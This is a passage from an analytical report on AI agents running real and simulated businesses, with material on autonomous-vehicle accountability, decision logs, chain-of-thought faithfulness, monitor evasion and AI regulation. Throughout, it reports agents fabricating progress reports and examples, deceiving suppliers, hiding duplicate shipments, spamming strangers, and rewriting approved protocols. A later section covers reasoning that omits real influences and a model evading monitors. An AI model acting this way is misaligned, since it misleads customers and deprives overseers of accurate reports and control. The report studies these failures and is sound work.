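Andon Labs next gave agents businesses that were open to the public. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a $100,000 budget, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna chose the shop's brand, stock, prices, opening hours and staff. By August 2026, the shop had made sales but no profit. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a newspaper's account of a visit in September, when there were no customers in the shop.

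Andon Labs, not the agent, legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone.

The Stockholm café opened on April 18, 2026 (Business Today, 2026). Its agent, Mona, ran at first on Google's Gemini, while human baristas made the coffee. Mona handled much of the preparation well. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers.

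Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that in June a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of an initial 300,000. Much of the early spending went on setting up the business, so the June figure makes ordinary trading look worse than it was. But trading was still weak in November. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days that month, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

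Even a free model wouldn't have made the café profitable. Ten purchases at 60 kronor bring in 600 kronor. If a barista costs 200 kronor an hour, that covers three hours of work, leaving nothing for rent or coffee beans.

### Companies staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup in which AI agents held nearly all the jobs, and documented it on his podcast. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), Ratliff shared the chief executive job with one agent, and others headed sales, technology and human resources. Each agent had its own email address and phone number. The agents also supervised a human intern.

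In a highly structured setting, the agents took less than three months to produce a working prototype of an app that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate. By May 2026 the app had some users but had earned nothing. Ratliff found that the agents generally couldn't keep a project going unless he kept prompting them, and that being the only human executive gave him more work because he had to check the agents' work.

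Sander Klous, a professor of AI and auditing in Amsterdam, had agents devise and run a company that sold T-shirts, mugs and canvases printed with AI art. The agents handled everything from the designs to the orders with a printing firm, while Klous and others acted as a supervisory board. Accountancy Vanmorgen, a Dutch trade publication, reports his verdict in the newspaper de Volkskrant that the company failed badly. Its article gives no sales figures, so the trial is more useful as evidence of how the agents behaved than of how much they could earn.

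Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven AI models $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the company's own unreviewed report, says that the agents sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing from customers. Together they spent about $360 of the money they were given, and running the models cost about $2,800 more. Almost all of them chose to stay idle most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. Staff stopped two agents after strangers complained about spam.

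### A simulated vending machine

Agents do much better in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending business. Epoch AI, a research organization, explains that an agent manages orders, prices and suppliers for a simulated year while dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. The table combines the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with the company's later post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

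| Model | Average final balance, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |

The leaderboard also includes margins of error, which are relevant to reliability. GPT-6 Astra's margin is 7% of its average balance and Opus 5's is 19%, so Astra, which earned the most, also seems to have been steadier. Opus 4.7 earned only 2% less than Opus 5 with a margin just over half as large, so an owner who cared about variance might prefer it. Five or six runs per model are too few to be sure of either comparison.

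Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, did surprisingly badly because it recognized the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model placed 12th and recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and complaints as exam questions. It also ordered in small quantities, so it missed out on wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly justified, since the simulation includes suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt. Its low score may be a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

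High scores in simulations don't transfer easily to real businesses either. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money by 31 in a simulation whose designers had supplied the customers, whereas the Stockholm café's agent had to find its own in a city with many other cafés.

### Erratic delivery

The café's deliveries were unreliable in Hannan and Freeman's sense. On some days the agent ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in. According to Andon Labs' own account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent also ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove.

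Andon Labs blames some of this on the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. When earlier orders drop out of the window, the agent may order the same goods again. A conventional stock database could prevent that, and the second phase of Project Vend introduced better inventory records. A program that picks out which events are worth mentioning to the staff would be harder to write.

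A barista told visitors that the agent had stopped ordering pastries and fresh food in the summer because some of it went to waste, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026). By November, the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball, and people who came for lunch walked out. If this account is right, the agent made the café's food more consistent, with almost no variation in waste, but did so by no longer selling what customers wanted.

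### False accounts

Agents made false statements in most of the trials. Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, and its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. At HurumoAI, the agent in charge of technology reported that mobile performance was up 40% when nobody had done any development. When Klous asked his company's AI controller about inconsistencies in its processes, it made up examples.

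Ratliff estimated that about 10% of what his agents told him was invented. Nothing marked the false reports, so he had to check everything they told him.

His agents also stored their fabrications in memory and later repeated them as facts. This could help them pass Hannan and Freeman's test of a consistent account. An investor who interviewed a HurumoAI agent twice might hear the same story both times, but would find that nobody had written any program code if they asked to see it.

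Agents also deceived outsiders. Andon Labs found that in Vending-Bench, Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms to suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The benchmark instructs agents to do whatever it takes to increase their balance, which probably encourages this behavior. GPT-6 Sol still came second, so any penalties for dishonesty in the simulated market were too small to make it unprofitable.

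Real people responded faster in Bottleneck Labs' trial. An agent built on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't requested. An agent built on Grok 4.5 sent so many messages to job seekers that one of them started a public discussion to ask who else was receiving them. Neither agent earned anything from customers, and the company shut both down within the 72 hours. This is a simple case of selection on accountability, though the people who complained were not clients, and it was the company rather than the market that ended the runs.

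### Rules and roles that changed

Klous had allowed the agent acting as chief executive to consult only the strategy director. The agents decided that legal questions should go to the chief legal officer and rewrote the communication protocol. Nobody with authority had approved the change, although it sounds sensible and, as Becker and colleagues pointed out, human employees also alter routines without instruction. An auditor who relied on the original protocol would have reconstructed the company's decisions wrongly.

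Claudius once announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In the second phase, an employee persuaded it to change who was in charge. After a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job of chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. Hannan and Freeman counted forms of authority as part of an organization's core, which they expected to change least.

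At a shop in San Francisco, the AI agent Luna wrote an attendance policy and then stopped applying it, although the text remained available. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts and received only warnings and extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision.

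Andon Labs also deliberately changed the café's routine by replacing Gemini with GPT-5.5. A barista told Nextgov/FCW that the agent had been relaxed before but now checked the stock box by box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. This is one employee's impression, but it fits the earlier examples of drift after a model change.

### What the trials can support

None of the trials had a comparison group. A person with $300, 72 hours and no product might also have earned nothing, and many cafés run by people lose money in their first year. Nearly all the trials had one site or one run per model, so luck and location could largely explain the financial results. Several used models that their makers have since replaced, and the simulations suggest newer ones manage stock and prices better.

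The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun, which made its job harder than a normal shopkeeper's. The café attracted visitors who wanted to talk to an AI manager, which helped the manager at first and may explain some of the later decline in trade.

Everyone involved also had a reason to seek attention. Anthropic sells the models it tested, Andon Labs has opened its platform to other users, Ratliff was making a podcast, and Bottleneck Labs invites readers of its report to subscribe to news of its experiments. The direction of the bias isn't obvious, because a company that sells agents benefits from a story of improvement, but a mistake like ordering 120 eggs gets more publicity than a correct order. The anecdotes therefore show which kinds of failure can happen but are a poor guide to how often they do.

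The trials are even weaker evidence about selection, because their sponsors protected them from it. By June the café had lost 94% of its starting money. An ordinary café would probably have closed, but this one was still open in November. Andon Labs had reasons other than profit to keep it going, as do the towns and employees that sustain what Meyer and Zucker call permanently failing organizations.

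### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis come closer to a test of organizational selection, because they operate at scale, they can hurt people, and regulators can stop them. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in several American cities with no driver in the car.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis and human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted the taxis' crashes from the reports that federal rules require Waymo to file, regardless of fault, and estimated human crash rates from police reports and traffic volumes in the same areas. They left out freeways, gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, and allowed for crashes that people never report to the police.

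Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer with suspected serious injuries. The 85% figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). Waymo later reported reductions of about 90% for serious injuries and about 80% for all injuries, based on 127 million miles to September 2025.

Waymo has an interest in the result, and its estimate of unreported human crashes could be wrong. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re avoided part of this problem by using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo also took part in that study, but both results favor its cars, and they come from different kinds of records.

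The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober professional. Nor had the cars driven far enough to settle whether their death rate is lower. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as people. This is the 3/n rule again, and Waymo's 127 million miles were less than half the required distance. Crash rates also omit failures that hurt nobody, such as a taxi that stops in the road and blocks a fire engine.

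### Remote staff, stoppages and recalls

Waymo's taxis still depend on people. When a car can't interpret a situation, it can send a question to remote staff, who answer or suggest a path while the car's software stays in control. In early 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 such workers on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars.

One worker for every 43 cars is enough only if the cars need help at different times. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the city. Suppose 1% of 3,000 cars normally need help at once. Seventy workers can easily handle those 30 requests,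 but if a shared cause raises the share to 10%, 300 cars need help and 230 of them have to wait.

The recalls also involved shared faults. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars after some had hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December, it recalled the software of more than 3,000 because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Because these recalls are software updates, one fix can reach every car without a garage visit, but the fix may not work. The school district in Austin, Texas, kept reporting violations after Waymo sent out an update in November, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

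Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion in February 2026, despite the outage and the recalls. Investors evidently judged it by its general record and prospects, and tolerated some conspicuous failures. This is consistent with selection for reliability, but only weakly, because Waymo still relied on investors' money and hadn't yet had to survive on its fares.

### Cruise's lost permits

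General Motors owned most of Cruise, Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over as it usually would, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's employees met regulators the next day. They intended to let a video show what had happened, but the internet connection was poor, and they never mentioned the dragging aloud. A law firm that Cruise later hired found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The firm concluded that Cruise had not set out to deceive the regulators, and blamed the omission on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

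On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. The department said that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The state's Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, the company admitted in a criminal case to giving federal regulators a false report.

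The fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the business. Losing the permits did far more damage, because a taxi company that can't carry passengers can't earn back its investors' money. This is close to the mechanism behind Assumption 1.

The case also shows a limit to Hannan and Freeman's remark that an accountable organization need not tell the truth, because the car had recorded the whole event and regulators could demand the video. The software had failed on the road, but it was people who failed to account for the event, because they had an accurate record and did not explain it.

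General Motors ended its funding for Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension of Cruise's permits had probably made both problems worse, but it may not have been decisive. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their own driverless car venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. The collision itself was also a severe error, so nobody can tell how long the permits would have stayed suspended, or whether General Motors would have kept paying, if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning.

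## Do an AI system's records show how it reached a decision?

Regulators could find out what the Cruise taxi had done because it had recorded the collision. An AI agent's decision to refuse a refund is harder to reconstruct, because much of it takes place inside a language model. Suppose a student returns a kettle 20 days after buying it, in the last week of term. The shop gives refunds on unused goods returned within 60 days. Its AI agent looks up the order, examines a photo of the kettle and refuses the refund, telling the student that the kettle shows signs of use. The agent's memory also contains a note, based on earlier cases, that returns in the last week of term are suspicious.

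A decision record consists of the stored inputs, model version, actions, outputs and stated reasons that someone could use to reconstruct an AI decision. The record might help answer four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | What the shop needs | What this can prove | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The student's message, the photo, every tool call and its result, the reply | The agent looked up the order, opened the photo and sent a refusal | Whether the log leaves anything out |
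| Can someone replay it? | All of that, plus the model version, instructions, settings and memory | The stored responses lead to the same refusal | Whether the model would refuse again |
| What caused it? | The ability to rerun the same model on altered inputs | Refusals become rarer without the note | What happened inside the model on this occasion |
| Was it justified? | The policy in force that day and the evidence for each condition | The student was within the 60 days | Whether marks in the photo count as use |

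A decision can be justified even if the stated reason didn't cause it. If the kettle really was used, the refusal followed the policy, although the agent might have refused an unused kettle too.

### Advantages over human records

Software can log every action an AI agent takes, whereas a clerk who refuses a refund may write one line in the file, or nothing. Logging adds little delay and needs little storage. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) measured a typical delay of 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage per action in *Agent Flight Recorder*. At that rate, a million actions would fill about half a gigabyte, plus any photos and documents.

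The shop can also test causes by experiment. Suppose it runs the same model on the kettle case 100 times with the note and 100 times without, and the agent refuses 90 times with the note and 20 times without. At most about 20 of the 90 refusals would have happened without the note, so the note caused at least 70 of them, or 78%. The shop can't run this test on a human clerk, who would remember the case from the first trial.

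Reruns can miss a cause if two inputs are each enough to produce the decision. If either the note or a scratch in the photo would make the agent refuse, it will still refuse when only one is removed, so the shop has to vary both.

To show that a decision was justified, the record must also identify the rules. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a log that stores the version of the rules applied and how the software evaluated each condition. In the kettle example, two dates would settle whether the student met the deadline. Whether the kettle was "unused" depends on how a person would judge the photo, and the log can only preserve the photo.

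### Replays and reruns

A replay can mean playing back the model's stored responses or calling the model again. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that plays back stored responses, which gives the same result every time because it never calls the model. This kind of replay can show how the rest of the software turned a response into a refusal, but not whether the model would respond that way again. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) similarly aims to reconstruct what changed and why the process accepted the result, without reproducing the model's exact words.

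Even replaying a decision depends on how a firm organizes its files. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this with 44 records from agents that develop financial strategies. A language model acting as auditor searched each record for particular pieces of evidence. When the files were in order of workflow stage, with links between them, the model found all the evidence and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were not in that order, and 27.6% when it had only the final files. The researchers could not replay any of the decisions in either case.

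Logs can also mislead because of choices that seemed minor at the time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) acknowledges that when its software couldn't read an agent's decision, it entered a default label such as "investigate". The records don't show which labels were defaults, so an auditor might mistake a default "investigate" for a cautious decision by the model.

Asking the model again has other limits. The answer may differ even with random sampling turned off, so one rerun that grants the refund proves little. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model or, as *NovaFabric* (2026) warns, changed it without notice. If the student complains after the model is withdrawn, the shop may still be able to play back the refusal, but it can no longer test whether the note caused it. The shop would have to run such tests while the model is available, or use an open model and keep the weights.

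### Do models state their real reasons?

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Storing this reasoning can record what caused an answer only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reveals what actually influenced the model.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so detail was not a sign of faithfulness. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of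 the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes and extends the researchers' method.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The rate also depends on the classifier used to judge the responses, and a different one gave an overall rate of 82.6%. These numbers are therefore a poor guide to how often a refund agent would disclose its reasons, but both studies found many cases in which a model did not disclose an influence on its answer.

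How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They did so in only 35.5% of cases when the hint was that they had given the same answer before, compared with 79.4% when it came from an unauthorized source. The agent's note about suspicious returns is more like the first type, because it contains the agent's own earlier conclusion.

Using a rough keyword search, Young also found that about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. A shop that stored only the agent's replies to customers would lose most of these admissions. It may be unable to store the full reasoning, because some AI suppliers provide only a summary.

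*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider its answer, find a good argument and write it down, in which case the argument would be part of the real cause. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of faithfulness, but an auditor investigating the kettle would still want to know about the note.

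### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful evidence if a reader, usually another model, can infer from it what an agent did or what influenced it. Researchers call this monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model, the monitor, answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final answers, or everything. When it saw only the reasoning, the monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

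OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap largely closed when Astra wrote longer reasoning, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The kettle's "signs of use" could be the same kind of justification.

The monitor did better with Astra than with Sol when it had only actions and final answers. OpenAI considers some of this improvement meaningless, but Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often in two tests. Monitors with access to the reasoning still generally did much better than those with only actions and answers, so a firm has good reason to store all three if its supplier allows it.

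OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to try. The company says Astra is less likely than Sol overall to break security and safety restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that passes a model's calculations through the same layers repeatedly. The spread of this design may matter more than Astra itself, because the experts feared that other companies would take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

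### People also explain themselves afterward

A clerk's explanation is not necessarily a better record. In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

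Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some cited features, such as earrings, that only the face they had rejected had.

The experiments involved quick choices about unimportant things, and a loan officer who works through a checklist may know her own reasons much better. The experiments also used different measures from the tests on models, so they can't establish whether people or models explain themselves more faithfully. But they do undermine the assumption that replacing a clerk with an agent sacrifices a true account of the decision. One advantage of the agent's reasoning is that it comes before the answer and can shape it, whereas a clerk may not think about her reasons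 until the customer complains.

### Would an unfaithful explanation pass Hannan and Freeman's test?

Hannan and Freeman require only a consistent account of proper procedure, and the agent could easily give one for the kettle refusal. The policy excludes used goods, and the agent examined the photo and cited the policy in its reply. Someone reading that account alone would find no contradiction, even if the note actually caused the refusal.

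Selection might even favor unfaithful explanations. If an agent told the student that it distrusted returns at the end of term, the shop could lose a customer and get a complaint. An agent that mentioned only signs of use would cause less trouble. If customers and investors see only the replies, shops have a reason to prefer agents whose explanations are acceptable, whether or not they are true.

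A false account is harder to keep consistent over thousands of cases than in one. Suppose the agent refuses 5% of returns for signs of use in an ordinary week and 30% in the last week of term. Students may return more used goods then, but the shop could check by having the agent judge the same photos with the dates and the note removed. If refusals fell to 5%, the stated reason would no longer be credible. An outsider with the full log and the same model could run the same test, so an invented reason is easier to expose in an AI system than in a clerk. But the shop can prevent outside testing by refusing access or not keeping the records.

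### Records that are hard to falsify

An outsider also has to trust the record. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for building agents. In all of them, only the software that ran the agent wrote the record. One widely used program, SWE-agent, sometimes rejected a model's reply without recording the reply or the rejection. This left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the records revealed them.

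The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the code. If each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, editing an entry later breaks the chain. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the software also regularly publishes a hash of recent entries on a public blockchain, so that the operator can't quietly replace the whole log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that still works after the operator erases customers' personal data, because it depends on hashes of the data rather than the data itself.

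A hash chain can't detect entries that were false or missing from the start. When Dai and colleagues made one program omit or invent part of the model's output as it wrote its log, the chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. A human panel reading carefully also missed most of the records that the researchers had altered afterward, flagging 37% of them and 10% of the unaltered ones.

A second record kept outside the agent's software worked much better. By comparing the two records, Dai and colleagues detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In the kettle example, the second record could be the email provider's log of the refusal. The bank's records wouldn't help, because a refused refund involves no payment.

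*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains why outside records matter more for proving good conduct than for proving misconduct. If a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders, one unapproved email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm needs records that would have revealed any unapproved email. The agent's own log isn't enough because the agent might have left one out.

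In *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, Zhu (2026) designs records for a whole organization run by agents. The design has separate stores for work in progress, the history of accepted actions, finished work and shared knowledge. Agents can't edit the history, and nothing enters shared knowledge without a reviewer's approval. Requiring approval might have stopped HurumoAI's agents from storing made-up claims and later repeating them as facts, though a reviewer built on the same model could approve those claims.

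Researchers have tested these proposals to very different degrees.

| Proposal | Main protection | Tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain with codes on a public blockchain | Detected every type of tampering in simulated logs; used five real agent runs to check speed |
| Dai and colleagues | Second record outside the agent's software | Detected 64 of 66 alterations in records of real agent runs |
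| Zhao | Claims checked against records from different writers | None; the worked example is invented |
| Zhu | Separate stores with different rules for writing | A prototype and small trials |

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's private reasoning out of their records. They argue that it varies between models and versions, that it may contain private information, and that the supplier may forbid customers to store it. Zhu deliberately leaves it out too. A shop that used either design could prove what its agent did with the student's request, but would still need reruns to find out why.

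## Would AI decision records satisfy regulators, auditors and courts?

The law is often stricter than Hannan and Freeman's test, which requires a consistent account. A shop that can prove what its agent did about the kettle, but not why, would satisfy some regulators, auditors and judges. Others would want the agent's actual reasons or a person who takes responsibility, and a log can't provide either.

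### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or price life and health insurance. Those duties would apply to a lender's agent but not to a refund agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the firms that develop high-risk systems, to build systems that record events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system operates, but they don't have to show why it reached a particular decision. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, the firms that use the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A lender that adapts a general-purpose language model to assess credit would probably be both a provider and a deployer.

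An agent's ordinary log could meet these duties cheaply. But a customer in England usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a firm that deleted its logs after six months, as soon as the act allowed, could have no record to show a judge.

The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above, according to National Law Review, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

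Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other duties, so it is less clear whether the postponement applies to it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already requires European lenders to explain automated decisions. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to the court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable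 the person to understand and challenge the decision.

The customer was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the judgment quoted by datenschutz notizen. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

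The word "actually" makes this test much stricter than Hannan and Freeman's. A plausible story about proper procedure would fail the test if something else had caused the refusal. Since a model's stated reasoning may leave out what influenced it, a lender can't safely copy that reasoning into a letter. But the lender can rerun the application with a higher income or fewer debts and report what changes. The court's suggestion suits AI systems well, as long as the lender still has access to the model.

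In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in 2022 that a lender isn't excused because its algorithm is too complex to explain, but the duty comes from the regulation and would apply without that guidance.

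Randomness creates an unanticipated problem for these rules. Suppose a language model would refuse the same application in 60 runs out of 100. The applicant's debts may explain why refusal was more likely than approval, but any given refusal would also be partly due to chance. The lender could run the application 101 times and follow the majority decision, which would be refusal about 98% of the time. The outcome would then depend much less on chance, but reaching it would take 101 times as much computing.

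As with the insurance letters, it would be cheaper to use the model only to extract facts and make the decision with a fixed formula. If an applicant needs 650 points and gets 610, having lost 30 for late payments and 25 for existing debts, the lender can take the reasons directly from the calculation. The reasons will still be wrong if the model misread a bank statement, but the applicant can recognize and dispute that error. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumers' applications and the information they used for 25 months, so the evidence needed to correct it should still exist.

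### Duties that require a person

Even a complete log doesn't meet the AI Act's requirements for human oversight, which are separate from its rules on logs. Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Under Article 26, deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

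In most cases these articles don't require anyone to approve each decision. A lender's agent could refuse applications by itself while trained employees monitored the results and could intervene. The act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Generally, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so these systems can't operate autonomously.

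The GDPR goes further than Article 14 for some decisions. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person get a human to intervene and contest the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when automated decisions are lawful.

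A company might not avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the machine's recommendation. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank would be taking a risk if it described its staff as the decision-makers when they approved almost everything its AI agent proposed, as users of Claude Code do.

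Human review on request takes much less staff time than human approval of every decision. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications a year, 2% of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes 30 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours a year, compared with 5,000 if an employee had to examine every refusal. Article 22 can therefore be compatible with a business in which AI makes nearly all the decisions. The hours would rise if applicants used their own AI agents to request a review of every refusal.

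### Bank supervisors

Banks have long had to manage model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. In April 2026, American supervisors replaced their main guidance on the subject, which dated from 2011, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. It recommends testing a model before use, monitoring it afterward, keeping documentation and an inventory, and having independent experts with enough influence to get changes made. It also advises banks to consider whether several models share data or assumptions and so could fail together.

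The new guidance isn't enforceable, and it expressly excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers an ordinary statistical credit score, but not an agent that reads a loan application and decides whether to approve it. Banks remain responsible for choosing suitable controls for such agents, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

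On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for examiners (OCC, 2026). The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term the federal government adopted in October. It bases scrutiny on how much harm an agent could do rather than how sophisticated it is. A simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

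National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists measures for banks to consider, including human approval for consequential decisions and records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework also includes the question of whether a bank could trace an output to reasons good enough for a credit refusal notice. The framework places real-time credit decisions in its most critical tier.

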